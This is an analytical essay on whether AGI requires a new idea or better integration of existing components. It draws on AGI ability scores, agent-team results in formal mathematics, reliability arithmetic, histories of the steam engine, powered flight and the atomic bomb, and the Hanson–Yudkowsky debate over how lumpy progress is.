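Anyone who says that the parts exist needs a list of them. Goertzel took his list from his own theory of the mind, while Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) took theirs from psychology in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. They divide those abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of factor analysis. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities below it and more than 80 narrow ones at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a standard version lists 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six that concern the body or the senses and made ten categories from the rest, each worth 10 points out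 of 100.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The tests are often easy for people. An examiner testing memory storage, for example, might ask for a grocery list mentioned the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that "capability contortions" hide such gaps in products. A model that can't form lasting memories can reread an enormous input instead, and one that recalls facts unreliably can search the web. These substitutes work up to a point, but rereading a long input takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

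"A Definition of AGI" also warns against relying on the total score, because a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would still have a kind of amnesia. The total depends heavily on adding the ten scores. If they were multiplied, on the theory that a mind is only as good as its weakest part, GPT-5 would get zero because one of its scores is zero. Hou and colleagues found that psychologists' categories predicted language models' scores no better than random groups of tasks did, so the ten abilities may describe people well without being a good list of what engineers have to build.

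### How big the gaps are

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) estimates what it would take to fill each gap in this inventory. Khoja also co-wrote the definition. The paper distinguishes "business-as-usual" engineering from a "standard breakthrough", such as the first reasoning models of 2024, and from a "paradigm shift", such as the arrival of pretrained transformers.

Khoja and Hiscott put almost every gap in the first group, mostly because scores were already rising fast. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o had scored 43.8 per cent and GPT-5 scored 70.8, while people average 88.9. On a test of spatial memory, the score had risen from 38.8 to 59.7. Some apparent failures of reasoning also seemed to be problems with vision. On a visual IQ test, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given the puzzles as written descriptions. Khoja and Hiscott are less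 convincing about intuitive physics. The best models barely beat chance at telling whether a video showed something physically possible, so there was no trend to extend, and the two could only hope that general progress would help. This is also the ability that Yann LeCun thinks requires a new kind of system.

They thought only one gap, continual learning, needed a breakthrough, and that it would be a standard one. Khoja gave a 50 per cent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and 80 per cent by the end of 2030. Their position is nearer to the missing-idea view than it first appears. Demis Hassabis also expects to need one or two breakthroughs and also names continual learning. They and Hassabis differ from Deutsch over the kind of discovery needed, which they expect to come out of ordinary AI research.

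The models of late 2026 have no official score. In August the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Other results show which gaps have narrowed. GPT-5 got no points for working out unstated rules from feedback, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now do this in unfamiliar games, often in fewer moves than people need. Google's latest models seldom guess when they don't know a fact, though OpenAI's still do. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Astra also scores 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs. Memory has changed least. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, credits Astra with learning during a session but says "the learning dies with the run". So far Khoja and Hiscott's sorting has held up fairly well, including their choice of the hardest problem.

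AGI Society published its comparison after Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced in September that AGI had arrived. The society found no generally accepted test for such a claim, and noted that abilities spread across several systems have not been combined in any one of them. Someone talking to Astra, for example, does not benefit from Google's restraint about guessing.

### One model, two ways of connecting it

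Astra's results in those games also show how much can depend on how the parts are connected. The games are from ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 test and come without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. A program called a harness shows the model each position, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored at most 62.7 per cent with a standard harness, which kept only the notes it chose to write. It reached 99.9 per cent with a harness that also kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. At low reasoning effort, the same change raised its score from 17.5 to 98.0 per cent.

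An earlier model had shown the same effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. The standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

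The harness was wasting reasoning ability that the models already had, though anyone who saw only the lower scores could easily have concluded that they lacked it. But OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so the better harness restored the conditions they were trained for. This fits Goertzel's comparison with bodily organs better than it fits the idea of parts that anyone can bolt together. ARC Prize does not regard Astra as AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

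### Departments and markets

*AGI Systems*, a chapter of the textbook *Machine Learning Systems*, states the existing-parts view most directly, calling AGI "primarily a systems integration challenge rather than an algorithmic breakthrough". It compares such a system to a company in which a chief executive sets the strategy and specialised departments do the accounting, engineering and legal work. ChatGPT already works a little like this, since its language model can call on web search, a code interpreter and an image generator. The chapter argues that engineers can improve one component without retraining the rest, and can trace a mistake to the component that made it. This is true of a web search tool but less so of memory, judging by how much Astra depended on a harness that suited its training.

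In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is an AGI, without anyone having to plan it. In their example, one agent receives a request for a financial report. It sends a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to write code that analyses them, then combines the results. Specialist agents would survive because they are cheaper than one huge model for most jobs, and shared communication standards would let them find and hire one another. General ability could then build up gradually, or arrive suddenly when somebody introduced a better way of assigning the work. People might not notice, since no single system would have changed. The researchers propose watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can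 solve, across a wide enough range of subjects.

Their example is out of date, because one strong model with the right tools can now produce the whole report. A patchwork needs members with different strengths, and each improvement in general models removes some of those differences, though cost may preserve others.

### Why joining is hard

Every additional step is another opportunity to fail. If a task has ten steps and each succeeds 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all ten succeed is

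0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

At 99 per cent per step, it is about 0.90. Longer tasks are much less forgiving:

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

A component that looks nearly finished when tested alone can therefore be useless in a long chain. Raising the success rate per step from 95 to 99 per cent may look minor on a benchmark, but it can turn a system that almost never finishes a 100-step job into one that finishes more than a third of the time.

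Connections can fail even if the components work. Ten components form 45 pairs. If every pair had to exchange information and each exchange went right 99 per cent of the time, the system would work only 64 per cent of the time.

Checking and retrying change the arithmetic. Suppose a checker catches every failure and the system gets one more attempt at each failed step. A step that used to succeed 95 per cent of the time now succeeds 99.75 per cent of the time, and all ten succeed 97.5 per cent of the time. Real checkers miss things. If a step succeeds with probability p, the checker catches a share c of the failures, and the system repeats the step until the checker is satisfied, the chance that the accepted result is right is

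p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

With p at 0.95 and c at 0.8, this comes to about 99 per cent per step, or 90 per cent over ten steps. More attempts will not raise these figures, because the remaining errors are the ones the checker can't detect.

Retrying also assumes that a second attempt has a fresh chance of success. A system that has misunderstood its task will probably misunderstand it again. If half the failures were like this, the ten-step task would succeed at most 78 per cent of the time, even with a perfect checker and unlimited attempts. Adding more agents would help only if some of them understood the task differently.

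### What teams of agents have done

Formal mathematics is the best place for this method, since Lean checks proofs almost perfectly. In August 2026 Anthropic used dozens of Claude agents to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. Mathematicians expected translating it into Lean to take years, because a Lean proof must include every step that a human reader would fill in. The agents took 11 days and wrote 13 million lines. The finished proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

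In their first, failed attempts, the agents made some early progress but then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic credits the later success to Prove2Me, a new platform from a group at Columbia University. The group's laboratory, DAPLab (2026), describes the platform's "simple but key idea" as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. Agents could see which theorems were still missing and what depended on them, and could search for existing results by description instead of proving them again.

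Lean can reject a bad proof, but it can't stop an agent from spending days trying to prove a false statement. Other agents therefore usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones early, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. On the third day, one agent pointed out an error in the plan of another, which then dropped its approach. The agents were bad at predicting their own speed. On the fifth morning, their shared plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the proof of a major theorem by Barry Mazur, and they finished it that evening.

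The only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. The researcher Tianyi Peng occasionally set priorities, for example by asking for Mazur's theorem soon. But the agents followed a published version of Wiles's argument and adapted 106 files from earlier projects. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same job, says the result reveals nothing new about mathematics, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. That makes the project an unusually clean test of joining, because the ideas were all available and the difficulty was to fit thousands of pieces together without losing track of them.

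Teams can also find new mathematics. Quanta Magazine reports that in September, 10,000 OpenAI agents directed by mathematicians showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. This settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and Lean confirmed the proof. The agents ran on an unreleased model stronger than Astra, so it is hard to say how much of the success came from teamwork and how much from running 10,000 copies of a better model.

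The agents in the Fermat project also ran on a single model. They divided the work but were not specialists with complementary talents, so these results provide little support for the patchwork hypothesis.

Outside mathematics, teams of AI agents have a more mixed record. In December 2025, Yubin Kim and colleagues, including researchers from Google and MIT, compared single agents with several kinds of team. On financial analysis, which is easy to split into separate tasks, a team with a coordinator did about 81 per cent better than a single agent. On planning tasks where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. Those models are now old, but the reason for the difference probably still applies. A sequential task has little to divide, and the agents spend effort passing one another information that a single agent would already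 have.

### Do the parts really exist?

In 2012, the parts existed only in a weak sense. Researchers had methods for vision, planning and language, but most worked far below the human level, and nobody had invented the transformer. If the best engineers in the world had spent that decade joining the components of 2012, they would probably have built something much less capable than GPT-4. Goertzel could answer that components don't each have to reach human level if they strengthen one another, but a reasoner can't make up for a vision system that misidentifies most of what is in front of the robot.

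The claim that the parts exist is much stronger now for knowledge, language and mathematics. For the other abilities, it depends on whose performance the parts must match. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, points out that employers want specialists for most jobs, not people picked at random. A part that matches the average adult's ability might satisfy the ten-ability definition and still be too weak for most paid work.

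Long-term memory is the hardest case for this argument. Searchable notes exist, but it is much less clear that anyone has built a memory system that makes a model steadily better at a job.

### Could the way of joining be the missing idea?

When Goertzel wrote that nobody had yet integrated the parts correctly, he came close to conceding that something still had to be discovered. If everything will work once somebody finds a single principle for organising a mind, then his view and Deutsch's differ mostly in where they expect to find it. Tomašev and colleagues allow for this possibility when they say that a smarter method of coordination could quite suddenly turn a network of agents into an AGI.

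The successes so far look more like separate repairs than a single breakthrough. Astra needed to keep its earlier reasoning. The Fermat agents needed a shared map of what depended on what, which software engineers have used for decades to decide which files to rebuild. Neither solution would have replaced the other, and neither required a theory of intelligence. This is some evidence that joining the parts is a long list of engineering problems, although people who were missing a general principle would also have to make separate repairs. A single new way of connecting existing models would support the missing-idea view if it improved them at nearly everything, including unfamiliar jobs that last for months.

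### The bitter lesson

The history of AI gives another reason for doubt. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued that researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped for a while, but that general methods of search and learning then overtook those programs as computers got faster. In speech recognition, for example, engineers used to join a model of sounds, a pronunciation dictionary and a model of word order. Later, a single network trained on recordings and their transcripts did the whole job better.

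*AGI Systems* cites AlphaGeometry as an example of parts joined well. A neural network suggests constructions and a logical program works out what follows from them. Together they solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024 Google DeepMind combined a successor with a second specialised system, had people translate the problems into formal language, and reached silver-medal standard. A year later, one of its language models reached gold-medal standard working in ordinary English, without either system. OpenCog was arguably overtaken in the same way, since networks trained only to predict text acquired some ability to reason and to learn while its developers were still connecting a reasoner to a learner.

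One reply is that Sutton was criticizing knowledge that people build in by hand, not the practice of giving a learning system useful tools. The mathematical agents of 2026 ran on large trained networks, as he would have predicted, but they still needed Lean and a shared record of their work. It is also common for people to connect parts by hand first and for models to learn the connection later through training. For example, users got better answers by asking models to reason step by step, and companies then trained models to do so without being asked. In that case, integration may still be most of the remaining work, but training would do much of it, and a carefully planned architecture like OpenCog would be the wrong approach.

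Sutton himself does not think language models will become AGI. In a September 2025 interview, he objected that they learn from what people have written rather than from the consequences of their own actions, and he said learning continually on the job would require a new architecture. In his essay, he warns against assembling a mind from hand-made parts, but he agrees with those who think a part is still missing for continual learning.

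## How earlier technologies were put together

The history of technology seems to support both sides. Nobody could have built an atomic bomb before the discovery of nuclear fission, however well they combined existing parts. But the first practical steam engine consisted mostly of parts that others had already invented. Powered flight falls somewhere in between.

| | Already available | New | Who joined them |
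|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine, 1712 | Boilers, pumps, pistons, the use of condensing steam to make a vacuum | A spray of cold water inside the cylinder, valves that the engine worked by itself | Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger, with John Calley |
| Powered flight, 1903 | Wings, light engines, data from gliding | Control in all three directions, better measurements of lift, an efficient propeller | Wilbur and Orville Wright, bicycle makers |
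| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Guns, high explosives, electromagnets, chemical plants | The chain reaction, fission, plutonium, large-scale separation of uranium | A US government project with more than 100,000 workers |

### The steam engine

In Newcomen's engine, steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston. A spray of cold water then condensed the steam and left a partial vacuum, so the pressure of the air pushed the piston down. The piston pulled on one end of a rocking beam, and the other end worked a pump in a mine. Air presses on everything with about 14.7 pounds per square inch. The piston of the 1712 engine was 21 inches across, so a perfect vacuum would have produced a force of

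π × 10.5² × 14.7 ≈ 5,100 pounds

The actual force was smaller because the vacuum was far from perfect. Denis Papin had moved a piston by condensing steam in about 1690, and Thomas Savery had patented a steam pump without a piston in 1698. According to Mårten Triewald, a Swedish engineer who worked on the early engines, Newcomen and Calley discovered the value of the spray by accident when cold water leaked into the cylinder.

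James Watt's improvement half a century later was much more like a single idea. While repairing a model of Newcomen's engine at the University of Glasgow, he found that it wasted most of its steam reheating the cylinder, which the spray cooled at every stroke. In 1765 he realised that the steam could condense in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot.

It took Watt another eleven years to get a commercial engine running. Newcomen's pistons fitted badly, and engineers sealed the gap with a layer of water on top. In Watt's engine, that water would have cooled the cylinder again, so he needed a cylinder so accurately round that hardly any steam could escape. Nobody could make a large one until about 1775, when the ironmaster John Wilkinson, who had found a better way to bore cannon, built a machine for the job. Watt's engines then used between a quarter and a third as much coal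 as ordinary Newcomen engines. A missing idea for AGI could likewise already be published but look useless because some component isn't good enough yet.

Sadi Carnot didn't work out what limits the efficiency of heat engines until 1824, 112 years after Newcomen's engine started pumping water out of mines. This counts against Deutsch's claim that programmers can't build a general intelligence until somebody can describe how it works, although a mine owner, like Goertzel's painter, could at least see whether the results were improving.

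### Powered flight

By 1900 aircraft designers had most of what they needed. In 1901 Octave Chanute, an authority on gliders, introduced Wilbur Wright's lecture to engineers, *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, by saying that steam engines now weighed only 10 pounds per horsepower and petrol engines little more. He thought the important problem left was stability.

An aircraft can tip its nose up or down, swing it left or right, or roll sideways, and a pilot has to control all three movements. Otto Lilienthal, the German glider pioneer, balanced by shifting his body. Wright and Wright explain in *The Early History of the Airplane* that they thought this method had no future because larger wings and stronger winds increase the forces that upset the machine, while the pilot's weight stays the same. They decided to twist the wings instead, so that the wind would restore the balance.

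Twisting the wings caused a new problem. The wing at the steeper angle should have risen, but it also met more resistance, slowed and sank, and the glider turned the wrong way. Adding a fixed vertical tail made the machine "absolutely dangerous". The brothers eventually solved this with a movable rudder that worked with the wings as they twisted. Rudders were ancient, but nobody could have learned how this one and the wings had to work together by studying either alone.

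Unreliable data were a worse problem for the Wright brothers. Their 1901 glider had nearly twice the wing area of their first, yet its lift fell far short of their calculations. They concluded that the published tables of air pressure were wrong. Recognised authorities disagreed by 50 per cent even about the pressure of wind on a flat plate facing it squarely. So the Wrights built their own instruments, including a wind tunnel. They used it to run thousands of tests on model wings, according to *The Wright Brothers*, a history of their work. They measured nearly 50 shapes at angles from 0 to 45 degrees, in steps of 2½ degrees, or roughly 900 combinations. They then treated a propeller as a wing that travels in a spiral, and designed one by calculation. It turned 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than earlier experimenters had managed.

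Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had more money and a better engine than the Wright brothers. In 1896 he flew an unpiloted model for 3,300 feet, according to Smithsonian Magazine. For the piloted version, he scaled the model up and concentrated on the engine. But doubling every length in a machine gives its wings four times the area and makes it eight times as heavy, so each square foot of wing must carry twice as much. Langley hired a car builder, Stephen Balzer, to make the engine. Langley's assistant, Charles Manly, then improved it until it produced 52 horsepower, whereas the Wrights had designed their aircraft for 8.

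Langley's aircraft had no control over roll, according to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*. He relied on wings set in a pronounced V, which tend to level themselves. The Wrights had rejected this arrangement because it works only in calm air. Both attempts to fly the machine in 1903 ended in the Potomac River, and the Wrights flew nine days after the second. The Science Museum Group records that Langley's aircraft fouled its launcher both times, so it never flew long enough for the lack of roll control to matter. His engine was excellent, but it could not make up for weaknesses elsewhere. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Aerodrome Fraud*, the curator Tom Crouch says that Langley's flying models convinced the Wrights that "the thing could be done".

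### The atomic bomb

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that if an atom struck by one neutron released two, those two could strike other atoms and release four, and so on. He knew of no element that would do this. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split. Physicists soon confirmed that the splitting nucleus also released extra neutrons, as Szilard's idea required.

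Whether a chain reaction grows depends on k, the average number of new splits that each split causes:

neutrons after n generations = neutrons at the start × kⁿ

Suppose a reactor starts with a million neutrons. After 10,000 generations, about 45 are left if each generation is 0.999 times the size of the last, but there are about 22 billion if the ratio is 1.001. Arranging the uranium slightly better, so that the ratio rises by 0.2 per cent, can turn a reaction that dies out into one that keeps growing. Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago first got the ratio above 1 on 2 December 1942.

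Most of the work was still to come. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the kind that can power such a bomb, and the two kinds are chemically almost identical, so the project had to build enormous plants to separate them. It also built reactors to make plutonium. In 1944 scientists at Los Alamos found that plutonium from these reactors would go off too early in the bomb they had designed, which fired one piece into another like a shell from a gun. They had to work out how to crush a ball of plutonium with precisely timed explosives instead. The first test took place in July 1945, six and a half years after the discovery of fission. The whole project cost about $23 billion in 2018 money (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*).

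The atomic bomb is the best example for the missing-idea view, since no combination of the explosives available in 1930 would have come close to its power. But Hahn and Strassmann weren't looking for a weapon when they discovered fission, and more money for bomb research in the 1930s might not have led to the discovery any sooner. Once physicists understood fission, they could estimate how much material a bomb would need before they had any. AI researchers have no comparable way to calculate what AGI requires.

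### Invention as combination

Arthur, whose hierarchy of components came up earlier, argues that all new technologies combine existing ones, and that some also use a newly discovered natural effect. This is true of both the steam engine and the bomb, so it doesn't help decide whether AGI needs a discovery. His experiment with Wolfgang Polak, *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2006), is more informative. Their program wired simple logic circuits together at random and kept any combination that met one of a list of needs as a component for later attempts. It eventually produced complicated circuits, including one that adds eight-digit binary numbers. When Arthur and Polak removed the simpler needs from the list, the complicated circuits didn't appear. So combining parts can produce complicated results without insight, provided that the intermediate steps are useful.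 AI has plenty of useful intermediate steps, because companies can sell systems that are well short of AGI.

Patents show how common combination is. Hyejin Youn and colleagues, in *Invention as a combinatorial process* (2015), studied US patents from 1790 to 2010 using the patent office's technology codes. More than three-quarters of the patents carried at least two codes. Roughly three in five introduced a new combination of codes, while new codes had become rare. Most inventors, then, work with existing kinds of technology. But this method gives every patent the same weight, so the count would hardly change if one patent in a thousand contained a discovery on which the rest depended.

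In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently, such as calculus and the telephone. They argued that once a culture has the necessary elements, somebody will probably put them together. If so, an idea whose elements already exist shouldn't stay undiscovered for long.

The historian Derek de Solla Price later showed that chance alone could produce many such coincidences. He imagined a thousand blindfolded men each reaching for one of a thousand apples. On average, about 264 apples are picked by two or more men, and 368 by none. So even when many discoveries are made simultaneously, many other ideas may remain undiscovered. In practice, people concentrate on the problems they think matter most, so a neglected idea is less likely in AI today than Price's example suggests,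 unless everyone is concentrating on the wrong problems.

Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark's *Architectural Innovation* (1990) examines what happens to firms when a product's parts stay the same but the connections between them change. One of its cases is machines for printing circuit patterns on silicon. In older machines the patterned mask touched the silicon, while newer ones left a tiny gap between them. The parts were nearly the same, but the gap changed how accurately they had to work together. Engineers at Kasper Instruments, a leading maker of the older kind, inspected a rival machine from Canon and dismissed it as a copy of their own. Canon's machine performed much better, and Kasper lost its lead. Experts on the parts can therefore fail to recognise a real advance in how they are joined. If AGI needs such an advance, an inventory of abilities like the one by Hendrycks and colleagues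 would not reveal it.

### A survey of sudden jumps

If single ideas often transform a technology, records of its performance should show sudden jumps. Katja Grace and others at AI Impacts looked for such jumps in 37 trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. They extrapolated each trend from past data and measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled. They left out first appearances because any change from zero to one would count as infinitely many years of progress, even if it were only a new brand's first scooter.

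Grace reports ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead.

| Event | Year | Record that jumped |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of structures |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Size of ships |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | The same |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object |
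| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of a bridge span |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight |
| Intercontinental missile | 1958 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic |
| A new ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction |

Another five events were worth between ten and a hundred years of progress. Grace's team picked many of the trends because people had suggested they might contain a jump, so the share of trends with a large jump, 32 per cent, is at best an upper limit for technology in general. Even in these trends, only 1.4 per cent of new records were large jumps.

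Over a thousand years, explosives went from about half the power of TNT to twice its power. Early nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT, an increase that would have taken another 5,600 years at the old rate of two doublings per thousand years. But nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same destruction, so Grace found no jump in cost-effectiveness.

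Only the bomb and the superconductor clearly depended on new basic science, though the bridge's designer did rely on a new theory of how stiff a long span has to be. Other jumps had more ordinary causes. The Great Eastern was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, apparently because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought building one that size was a good idea, and it lost money for years. The Paris Gun may have been possible earlier but not worth building, since it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Important ideas also don't always produce a jump. Grace looked for one from penicillin in US deaths from syphilis and found none; deaths fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. Whether progress was sudden or smooth is therefore only weak evidence of whether somebody had a new idea.

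### The Wright Flyer on both sides of an argument

In September 2021 Paul Christiano, who expects AI to pass through many intermediate stages, debated these examples with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thinks AGI could arrive very abruptly. How abruptly AGI arrives is a separate question from how many ideas it requires, because a machine can start working suddenly when someone adds the last of many familiar parts. But people draw on the same history to argue both questions.

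Yudkowsky thinks that steady work can lead to a sudden result. In his discussion with Christiano, he points out that a nuclear pile in Chicago almost sustained a chain reaction, but only an hour before one did. The Wrights also built earlier machines, but these "weren't prototypes that flew but 80% slower". On this view, a machine with 95 per cent of the necessary technology may have almost none of the effect.

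Christiano answered a week later, in his exchange with Cotra and Yudkowsky, that "you have to make the wright flyer much better before it's important". He thought this was also why so few people had been working on it. As a technology becomes more valuable, it attracts more money and people, and progress becomes more regular. He placed the atomic bomb at the far end of what is plausible, but noted that even the bomb took years and tens of billions of dollars. Yudkowsky had already objected that somebody could surely draw a graph that made the bomb look like business as usual too, for instance by dividing the destruction by the whole industry's spending.

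The Flyer's record supports both men. Its first flight lasted 12 seconds, and it was the first time a machine had carried a person into the air under its own power, flown under control and landed safely. Its best flight that day covered 852 feet in 59 seconds. Against a 20-mile-an-hour wind, it flew at about 30 miles an hour through the air but only 10 over the ground. The brothers had stayed up for more than a minute in their glider that same autumn, so the first powered flights did not improve on their time in the air. In 1904 they still sometimes lost their balance in turns.

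Progress looks sudden again when measured by the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Ocean liners averaged about 30 miles an hour by 1909, roughly as fast as the Flyer in 1903, so the Flyer would have been only about six years ahead of the ships if it could have made the crossing. But no aircraft could fly that far then. By the time John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across nonstop in 1919, aircraft had been improving for sixteen years, and the two men averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Range and speed had both grown gradually, but the record jumped once aircraft could fly far enough to cross.

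In a follow-up by Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked whether the Wrights had known an important secret, or whether other people had not cared enough to look for it. Christiano thought they "knew a bit of stuff", but that the more people have searched an area, the less likely a small idea in it is to have a large effect. By this reasoning, a missing idea for AGI is less plausible now than when Deutsch wrote in 2012, because many more people are looking. The history of flight weakens this argument somewhat. Hiram Maxim spent $100,000 on flying machines and Langley had government money, yet both concentrated on power while control remained unsolved.

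Bensinger also doubted that old inventions say much about AGI. Once you know that a shop is a bookshop, he argued, the share of all shops that sell books no longer matters. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied that if one technology in twenty had produced a huge sudden effect, he would start from a probability of 5 per cent and change it only for a specific reason. For the bomb, the discovery of entirely new physics would be such a reason. He saw nothing comparable in AI, and asked why AGI should not be ordinary AI on a larger scale. Facts about aircraft cannot settle their disagreement, which was about whether general intelligence is a different kind of thing from what neural networks already do.

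### Choosing the examples

People who argue from history choose their own examples, and the choice can decide the result. A commenter on *observed patterns around major technological advancements* complains that people can find any pattern they like by picking the technology, the period and the measure. One person cites the Wrights as proof that experts are too pessimistic, while another points to the lack of flying cars. Even a careful survey depends on choices like these. Grace's team put the Great Eastern about 400 years ahead of its time by assuming that ship size had been growing by a constant amount or a constant percentage each year. If they had assumed that the growth itself was accelerating, as the records of naval ships suggest, the figure would have been 11 to 13 years.

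The word "component" is just as flexible. Sailors had used rudders for centuries, but the Wrights were the ones who linked a rudder to twisting wings so that the two cancel each other's side effects. Whether they invented a component depends on whether the linked system counts as one. Likewise, a language model's searchable notes count as long-term memory under a loose definition but not under a strict one.

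Failed attempts also tend to disappear from the record. Every working machine has all its parts, so anyone who studies only successful inventions will find that the parts existed by the time somebody joined them. To judge the existing-parts view fairly, we would need to know how often people who thought they had all the parts were right. Nobody has a list of those people, and the ones we remember from the early days of flight were mostly wrong. The Wrights nearly made the same mistake. They began "with absolute faith in the existing scientific data", and discovered that one of their parts was defective only when their gliders produced less lift than they had calculated from the tables.

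## Few large ideas or many small ones in AI, and what follows for forecasts

In 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky began a long argument on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared at the time, about what would happen as machines approached human ability. Yudkowsky thought that one AI might improve its own design and leave everyone else behind within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected many firms to advance more or less together. They debated again in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. Hanson wrote afterwards, in *Debating Yudkowsky*, that the key issue was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking are. Economists would call this the lumpiness of progress, meaning the extent to which it comes in a few large steps rather than many small ones.

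### Ten insights or thousands

Yudkowsky thought that about ten insights separated the AI of the time from human ability, of which perhaps only one or two were important. His reasons included that humans have completely outcompeted chimpanzees and that people's scores on different mental tests share a common factor. He took both as signs that a change in the general design of a mind can have enormous effects. Hanson replied that humans pulled ahead by accumulating culture, which brings little benefit until a species has enough of it. He also saw no reason to think that people with high scores have a feature of brain design that people with low scores lack.

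Hanson thought that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Research on innovation in other fields had found that most of the value comes from small improvements, and older AI researchers tended to say that new designs were rearrangements of old ones. In 2016 he also compared AI to economies. One secret invention can transform a single product, but it barely affects a whole nation, because a nation does so many different things. A Go program is like a single product, but an AGI would have abilities as varied as a nation's, so he expected it to improve about as steadily as nations do.

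In 2023 a reviewer went through roughly 700 pages of the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky to see whose predictions had done better, and gave Hanson a slight lead overall. The reviewer judged that Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc, a project to type common-sense facts into a computer by hand that Hanson considered promising. Hanson correctly predicted that AI designs would converge and that researchers would easily reuse one another's work. He also put more weight on hardware, and the main advances since 2012 have needed rapidly growing amounts of computation. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a person's.

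Other readers disagreed, especially about language models. One fairly simple design acquired a wide range of skills, as a believer in a few powerful ideas might have hoped, while Hanson had expected much more separate work on each skill. But the models learned those skills from an enormous body of human writing, the accumulated content Hanson thought mattered most. Yudkowsky later said that GPT-3 had vindicated him, but the reviewer searched the debate and could not find a clear version of the prediction.

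Readers also counted insights differently. Sam Altman has described GPT-4 as a hundred or so small improvements on GPT-3. One reader answered that within a few years somebody would match GPT-4 with a simple program that differed from GPT-3 by at most two insights. Both could be right, since the first working version of anything tends to contain a lot that later proves unnecessary.

### Four systems taken apart

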